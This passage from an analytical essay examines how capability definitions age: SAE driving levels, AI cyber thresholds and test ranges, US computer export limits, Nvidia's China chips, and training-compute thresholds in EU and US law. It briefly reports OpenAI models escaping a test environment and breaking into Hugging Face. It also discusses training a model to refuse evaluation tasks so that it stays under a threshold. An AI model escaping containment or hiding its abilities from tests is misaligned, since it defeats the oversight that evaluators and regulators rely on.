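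A system's level also depends on its operational design domain. *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (2021) explains this as the operating conditions a system is designed for. These might be dry motorways at up to 60 kilometres an hour. The standard uses the term "fallback" for what happens when the system fails or those conditions end, and someone or something has to take over or bring the car to a safe stop.

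| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | – |
| 1. Driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2. Partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3. Conditional | System | System | A person who must be ready to take over | Limited |
| 4. High | System | System | System | Limited |
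| 5. Full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The levels apply to features, not to whole cars. A car can have level 1 cruise control and a level 3 feature for traffic jams, and the level at any moment depends on which feature is on. Automatic emergency braking has no level because it only intervenes briefly.

A vehicle's automation level indicates who has to watch the road, not how likely the vehicle is to crash, so a higher level doesn't mean better driving. A shuttle that follows one route around a company campus with nobody at the wheel is at level 4, while a car that can cross a continent under its driver's supervision is at level 2.

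### From an engineering standard to the law

SAE presents J3016 as a description that imposes no requirements, but governments have added requirements based on its levels. The US Department of Transportation used the six levels in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy, according to the trade news site Truckinginfo. In 2021 the federal road safety agency ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving, including some minor crashes at levels 3 to 5 that they would not have to report at level 2.

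States apply the standard differently. California requires a permit to test a level 3, 4 or 5 system on public roads, but not a level 2 system. A 2017 Texas law uses the standard's concepts without its numbers. It defines an automated driving system as one that can perform the entire dynamic driving task, and any fallback, without a human operator's intervention or supervision. A level 3 system that needs a person for the fallback therefore requires a testing permit in California but arguably isn't an automated driving system under Texas law.

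### Why the levels have lasted

SAE first issued the standard in January 2014 and revised it in 2016, 2018 and 2021. SAE's *J3016* (2016) kept the levels' original names, numbers and functional distinctions. *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles* (2023) found that the levels were still in use after the 2021 revision and that no other scheme was as widely accepted.

The main reason the driving automation levels have stayed usable is probably that they describe how the work is divided between the person and the car. Whether a person has to watch the road is as clear a question for a 2026 car as for a 2014 car, however much better the newer one drives. Applying the levels also doesn't require recruiting a human comparison group, and there is no test score that systems can max out.

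SAE has also kept the standard general. In an interview published by SAE (2021), the chair of the responsible committee spoke of keeping it at a "Constitution" level while other groups worked out the details. The committee still had to add terms in the 2021 revision, including remote assistance and remote driving, which matter if someone in an office can help a car or steer it.

Legal use may be another reason the levels have lasted. *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (2024) notes that people use them heavily for legal purposes even though researchers have criticised them. One criticism is that the levels give too little information about operating conditions. A proposed remedy divides level 4 into five kinds of road, from dedicated guideways to disorganised areas, which would separate a campus shuttle from a city taxi. But once statutes and permits refer to the old numbers, changing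 them is hard, so the levels could survive even if engineers preferred something else.

The definition of level 5 includes a comparison with people. SAE's example is a vehicle that can use all mapped US roads "navigable by a human driver". The ability to drive safely through a blizzard in which no person could see would not raise a car's level, because level 5 is the highest level and doesn't require that ability.

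### Tesla and the maker's stated intent

The standard's greatest weakness is that its levels are "assigned, rather than measured", a phrase *Unsafe At Any Level* (2020) quotes from J3016. They reflect what the manufacturer designed the feature to do. This makes sense because a driver who ignores the road while using cruise control is still responsible for watching it, and his neglect shouldn't raise the feature's level.

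But the rule lets manufacturers choose a feature's level. Suppose two companies install identical software. One tells owners to watch the road at all times, so its feature is at level 2. The other lets them read until the car alerts them to take over, so its feature is at level 3. In California, only the second company needs a permit to test on public roads, although the cars drive equally well.

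Tesla's letters to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) show how much can depend on this choice. In the letters, sent in late 2020 and early 2021 and later released through a records request, Tesla classified both Autopilot and Full Self-Driving as level 2. It explained that its new feature for city streets couldn't recognise or respond to some things, including road debris, emergency vehicles and construction zones, and said the finished version would remain at level 2.

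Missing abilities are a good reason to classify the system as level 2, and that classification was probably correct in 2020. But Tesla's statement about the finished version concerns what the company would ask of drivers, not what the software could do. A system could learn to handle debris, ambulances and roadworks and remain at level 2 as long as its maker told drivers to supervise it. In early 2022 the DMV told Tesla that it was reconsidering whether the feature should stay outside its rules on autonomous vehicles.

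Tesla, meanwhile, was selling a feature called "Full Self-Driving". *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (California DMV, 2025) reports that the department adopted a judge's conclusion that Tesla's names for its features were misleading. *Tesla dodges California license suspension after dropping misleading 'autopilot' marketing terms* (Fox Business) quotes the DMV's view that the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles when Tesla advertised them and still can't.

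The judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California. The California DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to stop using the name "Autopilot" (Electrek, 2026). Tesla discontinued Autopilot in the United States in January 2026. On 17 February, the DMV confirmed that Tesla had dropped the word from its marketing in the state and would keep its licences (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). Tesla had already changed the name "Full Self-Driving" to make clear that a driver has to supervise.

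This brought the advertising into line with level 2. Nobody had to test whether level 2 still described the software correctly, and J3016 provides no such test.

### Cyber thresholds that name an outcome

Unlike driving levels, cyber thresholds depend on what a model can do. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches High if it can develop working remote attacks on well-defended systems using zero-days (flaws the defenders don't yet know about), or if it can meaningfully assist complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites.

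OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) states the Critical threshold. A model meets it by finding and exploiting zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems "without human intervention", or by devising and carrying out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before releasing a model that reaches High, and even during development for one that reaches Critical.

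Neither threshold mentions a human expert, so OpenAI doesn't have to decide which experts to recruit, but it still has to decide how many systems are "many" and what counts as "hardened". On 7 August 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached Critical. It moved work on the model into more isolated environments, paused internal uses that didn't meet the stricter security rules, and extended monitoring to all of the model's work as an agent. A company that acts when it can't rule out a capability has less to gain from leaving the evidence unclear. Astra later became the first OpenAI model classed as Critical, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Astra Becomes First Model to Cross Critical Cybersecurity Threshold*.

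Different tests gave very different impressions of the same model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes ExploitBench as a benchmark that gives a model a vulnerability and measures whether it can develop a complete attack from it. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, up from 78.5% for its predecessor, according to Alex Goryachev, who writes about AI on a personal website.

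A model that has to find the vulnerability itself faces a harder task. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports such a test on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "Elite" ones. Irregular's test can therefore still measure improvement, which ExploitBench can no longer do.

The meaning of "hardened" can also change over time. If defenders use AI to find and repair flaws, a system that counts as hardened in 2029 will be more secure than one from 2026, and an unchanged model might no longer meet the threshold. That may be acceptable for a rule about present danger, but it makes the threshold a poor way to compare the capabilities of models from different dates.

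### From single challenges to whole networks

Early cyber tests mostly used "capture the flag" challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Cybench* (2024) collected 40 of them from professional-level competitions. Without extra guidance, the eight models tested in 2024 failed every task that took the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. By February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could solve nearly all 40 if allowed up to 30 attempts at each.

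The British institute AISI has its own set of short tasks, which is also close to saturation. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Without the limit, success rates are too high for the institute to calculate a time horizon. The limit keeps results comparable over time, but the results understate what a model could do with more tokens.

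AISI has therefore also built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack that ends in control of the whole network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. The table shows how often models completed each range.

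| Reported in 2026 | Range | Model | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 attempts |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs |
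| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower contain weaknesses planted by their designers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a better-protected network with no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

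AISI believes the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. Zero Energy resembles the second part of the threshold for that rating, since the models received only an objective and had to work out everything else. But Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists several ways the test was easier than a real attack. The network had automated protection but nobody on duty to respond to an intrusion, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, so the results measure the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

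The network was small and had no real users or cloud services, unlike most companies' networks. It isn't obvious whether a real company would be harder or easier to attack, because real networks have more defenders but also more old, neglected equipment.

### How many completions are enough?

A rule that applies when a model "can complete" an attack must specify a success rate. In April, Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, but an attacker who can try again needs only one success. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%.

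The rise from three to six completions in ten attempts between April and May could be chance, because the samples are small. A model with a true success rate of 45% would complete three or fewer of ten attempts about 27% of the time, and six or more about 26% of the time. The Zero Energy results are much clearer, although a model with a true success rate of 78% would still complete all 12 of 12 attempts about 5% of the time.

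Long tasks also make progress look sudden. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and the model gets one try at each. If it succeeds at each step 95% of the time, it completes the whole attack 19% of the time (0.95³²). At 99% per step, it completes 72%. Real models can often retry a step, but a modest gain in reliability can still turn occasional success into regular success, so a regulator who counts only completed attacks gets little warning.

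AISI's count of steps also measures the progress of models that don't complete the range. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Claude Opus 4.6, which had never completed the range, averaged 16. Because the range stays the same, AISI can also use it to compare models released at different times. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, a model released in June 2026 that anyone can download, got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. A government can use this gap to estimate how long defenders have before a capability becomes available without its developer's safeguards.

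### Training for the test, and tasks that nobody listed

A developer can train a model on Cybench's public challenges, whereas a private range without a planted attack route has no official solution to memorise. Developers can still build similar networks and train on those. If the model becomes better at attacking real networks as a result, it would be odd to call that cheating, because the threshold is meant to detect that ability. This training distorts the result only when it improves the test score more than the real ability.

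A developer that wants its model to stay below a threshold could train it to refuse the test's tasks. The model would fail the test while keeping most of the ability, and someone might later remove the refusals. A rule should therefore require testing with safeguards off, as AISI did for Zero Energy. It should also specify the number of attempts and the token budget. AISI found that models were still improving at 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the limit for its short tasks.

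Lists of tasks also have gaps. A model that could defraud thousands of people a day by telephone might not meet either of OpenAI's cyber thresholds, because it wouldn't have to break into a well-defended system. J3016 also covers only vehicles on roads, so a tractor in a field has no level however well it drives itself. Somebody has to notice a new kind of task and add it to the list, and if the list is in a contract or statute, changing it may take years.

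Even when a definition lists specific tasks, failing one may not show which ability a model lacks. AISI built Cooling Tower to test attacks on industrial equipment, but in April Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. Its failure was therefore poor evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment, and a regulator who read only "not completed" could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

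### Where people come back in

The condition "without human intervention" does not compare a model's performance with a human's, but the result still depends on what people do. Choosing the target presumably doesn't count as intervention, while correcting the model's plan does. It is unclear whether restarting a crashed run counts. A model that needed one hint a day would fail the condition, even though a criminal could easily supply the hint. OpenAI's High threshold covers some of these cases because it includes meaningful assistance to people. AISI's tests of Zero Energy did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

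Testers also use human time to convey how hard a task is. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take an expert 20 hours, which most readers will find more informative than its 32 steps. An error in that estimate would change the description of the task but not the model's result. If the true figure were 40 hours, Mythos Preview would still have finished the range three times out of ten. The same kind of error would change METR's time horizon, which is calculated from human times.

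The human reference matters more when testers use it to sort tasks by difficulty. AISI grades its short tasks by the experience they typically require: about one to three years for an "apprentice" task and ten or more for an "expert" one. Cybench grades its tasks by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a coding model from Meta, notes that some models did better on Cybench's hard tasks than on its medium ones. A model could therefore reach a threshold of "solves expert-level tasks" more easily than the label suggests. A rule that lists the actual tasks avoids this problem.

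New difficulty labels based on competitions will be harder to interpret. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) describes how AI agents can now reliably automate part of these contests. If the winning team used an agent, its time no longer shows how hard the challenge was for people. METR has the same problem with programmers who won't work without AI.

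## Computing power limits in US export controls since the 1990s

An exporter can work out from a computer's specifications whether it exceeds a limit on computing power, so the limit doesn't depend on what people can do or on how testers build a task. The United States has used such limits in its export rules since the early 1990s, so they provide the longest record of how a compute-based definition ages. They apply to hardware and measure operations per second, whereas thresholds on model training measure total operations.

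### Theoretical operations

The US government feared that fast computers would help other countries design nuclear weapons, missiles and military aircraft. In 1992, the Commerce Department defined a high-performance computer as one capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) (McLoughlin and Fergusson, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, 2006). Exporting a faster computer required a licence.

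The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), the rule that raised this limit to 1,500 MTOPS, explains how to calculate a rating without running a program or even switching the computer on. The exporter takes the speed of each processing unit, adjusts it for the length of the numbers the unit handles, and combines the results for all the units. For a simple unit that works only with whole numbers, the speed before adjustment is 1/(3t), where t is the time in microseconds that one addition takes. If an addition takes a hundredth of a microsecond, this speed is 1/0.03, or about 33 MTOPS.

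From 1996 the limit on computing power depended on the destination. Countries such as China, Russia, India and Pakistan were in "tier 3", where the US government saw a risk that buyers would use computers for weapons.

| Date of rule or announcement | Limit | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | Definition of a high-performance computer |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | Definition of a supercomputer |
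| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS | Civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS | Civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS | Civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | All buyers in tier 3 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | All buyers in tier 3 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | All buyers in tier 3 |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | All buyers in tier 3 |

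### How fast the limit had to rise

The limit rose 974-fold between 1992 and 2002, doubling about once a year. This growth overstates the effect of technology, because the 1992 limit was a general definition and the 2002 limit applied only to certain countries. For civilian buyers in tier 3, the limit rose 27-fold in the six years from January 1996, doubling about every 15 months.

Ordinary processors improved almost as fast. Intel's 386, a personal computer chip from 1985, ran at about 6 MTOPS, and a mass-market chip expected in late 2000 was rated at 6,100. Performance thus doubled ten times in 15 years, or once every 18 months. At that pace, a limit that only kept up with single chips would have risen 16-fold in six years.

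The limit rose faster than that because manufacturers also put more processors into each computer. The August 2000 increase allowed for an eight-processor machine rated at 26,000 MTOPS, which the government expected to be widely available within months. The January 2002 increase allowed for a popular type of server with 32 of Intel's Itanium chips, each rated at 6,500 MTOPS. Measured in the newest mass-market chips, the limit rose from fewer than five to 29 in about a year and a half.

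The limit for Iran and Syria shows what would have happened to the others if they had also stayed fixed. In 1994 the rules on exports to those two countries applied to computers of 6 MTOPS or more, and the anti-terrorism rules still used that figure in 2006. By 2004, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktop computers were rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, at least a thousand times the limit. The limit no longer distinguished an advanced computer from an office PC, though this did little harm to a policy of refusing those countries nearly everything.

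A government that raises a limit can miss some of the places where it appears. The Bureau of Industry and Security admitted in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) that officials had "repeatedly overlooked" a figure of 500 MTOPS in a provision on processing licence applications, although they had raised the main limit several times.

### Availability and danger

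GAO, the office that audits the government for Congress, objected in *Export Controls* (1998) that the limit was based on the computer market rather than on the danger the computers posed. The 1996 limits relied heavily on a Stanford University study, which concluded that computers of up to 4,000 or 5,000 MTOPS were already impossible to control and that those of up to 7,000 soon would be. GAO found no empirical evidence or analysis in the study to support this. Officials also couldn't explain why they had set the limit for military buyers in tier 3 at 2,000 MTOPS, well within the range that the study called uncontrollable.

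Basing the limit on danger would have been hard, because a computer's speed is a poor guide to what its owner can do with it. Engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced US fighter plane, on a supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. A Department of Energy study, which GAO summarised, found that personal computers were adequate for designing the simple nuclear weapons that a new nuclear state could build. It also found that India and Pakistan might make better use of computers in the 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS range after their nuclear tests of May 1998, because they now had test data to use in designing weapons.

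No single limit separated the dangerous uses of computers from the rest. The law required the president to assess every important military use of computers up to each new limit. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that the report justifying the 28,000 MTOPS limit discussed 22 uses, although a study for the government had listed 172 that ran on computers up to that speed.

Exporters could easily check a computer's rating, but they also had to find out whether a buyer in tier 3 was civilian or military, which sometimes only the US government knew. In one case, 17 computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. The higher limits of 1996 helped to cut the number of licences issued from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, but they didn't make it any easier to find out who would use a computer.

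### Clusters and a new metric

The most serious problem was that buyers could connect ordinary computers into clusters, in which many machines work on separate parts of a calculation at the same time. When the limit for tier 3 countries was 28,000 MTOPS, GAO reported that people had already built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from parts that anyone could buy. None of the parts needed a licence. One such cluster was at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country.

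The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, estimated that clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers. Clusters also took a lot of manual work to run. Some calculations can't be split into parts, so a limit on single machines could still restrict those. But connecting the computers added only 10 to 30% to their cost, and the software was widely available.

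GAO concluded that controlling individual machines was ineffective and that MTOPS was an outdated measure. The measure depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and did not account for how fast data moved between processor and memory. Two computers with equal ratings could therefore perform quite differently. By 1997, experts had found that real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two.

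In April 2006 the United States switched to adjusted peak performance, measured in weighted teraflops (WT). An exporter counts how many trillion operations per second a computer can do on numbers of at least 64 bits, the kind that most scientific calculations use, and multiplies the result by a weight of 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers, or 0.3 for other processors. With the limit at 0.75 WT, a computer with a peak of one trillion operations per second therefore needs a licence if it uses vector processors (0.9 WT) but not if it uses other processors (0.3 WT).

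The new formula concentrated the controls on specialised machines that clusters couldn't easily replace. It left most other machines uncontrolled and didn't stop anyone from building a cluster. This was probably the best available use of a hardware limit, but the weights were a rough judgement about the computers of the time, so they could also become outdated.

The choice of 0.75 WT was no better documented than the earlier limits. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold Does Not Fully* (2006) reports that auditors could not work out why officials had preferred it to the alternatives. The Commerce Department replied that its review had been thorough. Under the new limit, 28 of the 29 computers the department had licensed under strict conditions since 2002 could go to countries such as China without a licence. The new limit soon needed raising too.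 Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* quotes a rule implementing an increase agreed internationally in December 2009. The president did not report the change to Congress until February 2011, when the processors on sale were more than a year newer.

### The A800 and the H800

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips used to train AI. A chip needed a licence if its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processed, was at least 4,800, and if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second condition, the interconnect limit, mattered because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly share results.

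The A100, a chip from Nvidia, the largest maker of such chips, met both conditions. It does 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 312 × 16 is 4,992. Nvidia produced the A800 for Chinese customers. It calculates just as fast as the A100 but exchanges data at 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 was a similar version of the newer and much faster H100.

A customer might lose little speed by training on A800s instead of A100s. Suppose, hypothetically, that in each step of training, a group of A100s calculates for 80 milliseconds and then exchanges data for 12. With A800s the exchange takes 18 milliseconds, so the step takes 98 instead of 92, an increase of less than 7%. The slowdown would be greater in training that involves more communication, but a relatively small change in what the chip could do was enough to make it unrestricted.

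A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security removed the interconnect limit. It kept the limit of 4,800 on what is now called total processing performance, and added a limit on performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, a chip falls into the stricter category if its total processing performance is at least 4,800, or if its total processing performance is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92.

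Removing the interconnect limit was enough to cover the A800, whose total performance of 4,992 is above the 4,800 threshold, although Export Compliance Daily reports that officials said the density limit would capture the A800 and H800. The density limit was more important for preventing buyers from combining many small chips, the same problem that clusters had caused in 2000. If a chip has a total performance of 1,700 and an area of 250 square millimetres, three of them provide 5,100, more than an A100, although each is far below 4,800. Each chip has a density of 6.8, so the 2023 rule covers it.

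A manufacturer can still design around this limit by spreading the same circuits over 300 square millimetres, which lowers the density to 5.7 and moves the chip into a less strict category. The chip is as fast as before, but the design wastes silicon, so it costs more than slowing down a connection. The less strict category has its own limits, including a total performance of 2,400. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored about 2,368.

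The rule also depends partly on what a manufacturer says a chip is for. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists three criteria, including whether a chip is "designed or marketed" for data centres. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that some high-end gaming chips are exempt for this reason. As with Tesla's driving features, two products with similar abilities can fall into different categories because their makers describe them differently.

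In January 2026, for chips with a total performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, the bureau began to consider licences for China case by case instead of presuming refusal. These chips include Nvidia's H200, which is considerably faster than the A100. The older limits still determined which chips needed a licence.

### Fixed and moving limits

A precise hardware limit is easy to check and fair to exporters, but it is also easy to design around. Nvidia's engineers knew exactly which figure they had to reduce and by how much, whereas nobody could have designed a system to fall just short of the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. The government can add criteria, as it did with density and later with memory bandwidth, but each one gives designers another exact figure to aim for.

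Hardware progress causes the opposite error, because a fixed limit covers more and more ordinary products. CSET points out that the 2023 rule already applied to high-performing gaming chips as well as the chips needed to train the most advanced models. The density limit may become outdated especially fast, since chipmakers have always tried to fit more computing into each square millimetre.

Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose of the rule. If a government wants to keep another country a few years behind, it has to raise the limit as technology advances. If it wants the gap to grow, it can keep the limit fixed, which will restrict more trade every year.

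One proposal that GAO described in 2000 would have required a licence for any computer fast enough for a public list of the world's 500 most powerful computers, or for some higher place on that list. The limit would have kept pace with technology without a new rule every few months, much as an Elo rating compares chess programs with their current rivals. A related proposal would have based the limit on sales of mass-produced chips, and a US official objected that it had no connection to national security. The same objection applies to the list. If a weapon calculation needs 5,000 MTOPS, that requirement stays the same however many computers can meet it, so a limit that rises with the market will eventually allow such computers to be exported without a licence.

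## Training compute thresholds in European and American law

The European Union sets its training compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and California and New York set theirs at 10^26. These laws rely on estimates, mostly the developer's own, because a finished AI model has no specification that shows how many operations went into training it.

### How to estimate training compute

A language model consists mainly of parameters, which are adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, the model predicts each token of a huge body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. Each prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the adjustments takes about four more. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes roughly

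C ≈ 6 × N × D

The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives training compute of 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold and below the American ones.

Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only those count when estimating training compute. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. Pretraining it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

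A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware. Suppose it runs 20,000 chips for 90 days, each capable of 10^15 operations per second but achieving 40% of that in practice. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is 20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 6.2 × 10^25 operations.

### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This definition compares models with each other rather than with people, so the standard rises as the best models improve. The Act uses training compute only as a proxy for these capabilities, presuming that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

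A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. It can argue that the model is an exception. Otherwise it must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, developers have to count the compute used for pretraining, for later stages of training, and for generating synthetic data, which is training material written by another model. The Commission accepts estimates with a margin of error of 30%. A company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties only if its own training uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

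### The American thresholds

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced a threshold of 10^26 operations to American policy. Developers had to tell the federal government about training runs above that size and share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was only 10^23. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule from Biden's last days in office, also used 10^26 to identify the models it controlled. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025.

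California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It defines a "frontier model", according to the California Department of Technology, as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. A "frontier developer" is a person or company that has trained such a model or started to. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

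Most duties fall on large frontier developers. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, they must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a transparency report for each new frontier model. The law sets no standard for the contents, and developers below the revenue threshold need only provide a high-level report.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with tests based on money as well as compute. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes a bill of this kind that covered models costing about $100 million to train and some smaller ones costing at least $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing amendments with the legislature that brought it close to California's law, with the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. It takes effect on 1 January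 2027. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models.

### "Most Claude models"

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes the statement to Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer. The disclosure accompanied Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), an article about limiting the pace of development using pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

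Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that some of the models below 10^26 FLOPs had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and that some had used much less compute than that, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). He also said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Anthropic uses. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic didn't get below the threshold by leaving out the later stages of training.

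Anthropic's statement uses the word "most" rather than "all", and the difference has legal consequences. Another user in that discussion, Vladimir_Nesov, pointed out that the statement is consistent with the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations in training.

If even one Claude model has crossed the threshold, Anthropic is a frontier developer under California's SB 53, and its revenue makes it a large one. It must then publish a framework, but the law requires transparency reports only for models above the threshold, so reports on most of the Claude models released in 2026 would be voluntary. If no model had crossed the threshold and Anthropic had started no training run of that size, SB 53 wouldn't apply to it at all, although it makes some of the most capable models in the world. New York's act will work in much the same way from January. Biden's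 order, had it survived, would not have required reports on most of these models either.

In Europe, by contrast, any Claude model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. At least some seem to be in that range, since McCandlish expects a threshold of 10^25 to bring more Claude models under regulation. The presumption doesn't cover a model below 10^25. Such a model would still have high-impact capabilities under the Act's definition if it advanced the frontier of capabilities, but somebody would have to establish this by testing it.

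### The hack that California's law didn't cover

The gap in California's law may already have mattered. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

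McCandlish says this incident fell outside the rules because they rely on a threshold of 10^26 operations. He may be right, but by his own account Anthropic doesn't know how other developers train their models. SB 53 also makes a developer's loss of control of a frontier model reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. The break-in hurt nobody, so lowering the threshold alone would probably not have made it reportable.

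### How fast a fixed threshold ages

A compute threshold ages as fast as developers learn to reach the same capability with less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many tests into a single scale, which lets researchers ask how much compute models of different dates needed to reach the same score. Their estimate of the gain in efficiency is about sixfold a year. If the gain is g-fold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^26 / g^t after t years. It drops to 10^25 when g^t = 10, so

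t = ln 10 / ln g

For g = 6, this is 2.30/1.79 = 1.29 years, or a little over 15 months. The required compute halves about every four and a half months. The table also includes a threefold gain, which is the normal rate in Anthropic's safety policy.

| Years from now | FLOP needed, sixfold gains | FLOP needed, threefold gains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
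| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

Biden signed the order that set the American threshold about three years ago. If the compute needed for a given capability has fallen sixfold a year since then, a capability that would have taken 10^26 FLOP at the time would now take about 4 × 10^23, less than was used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3.

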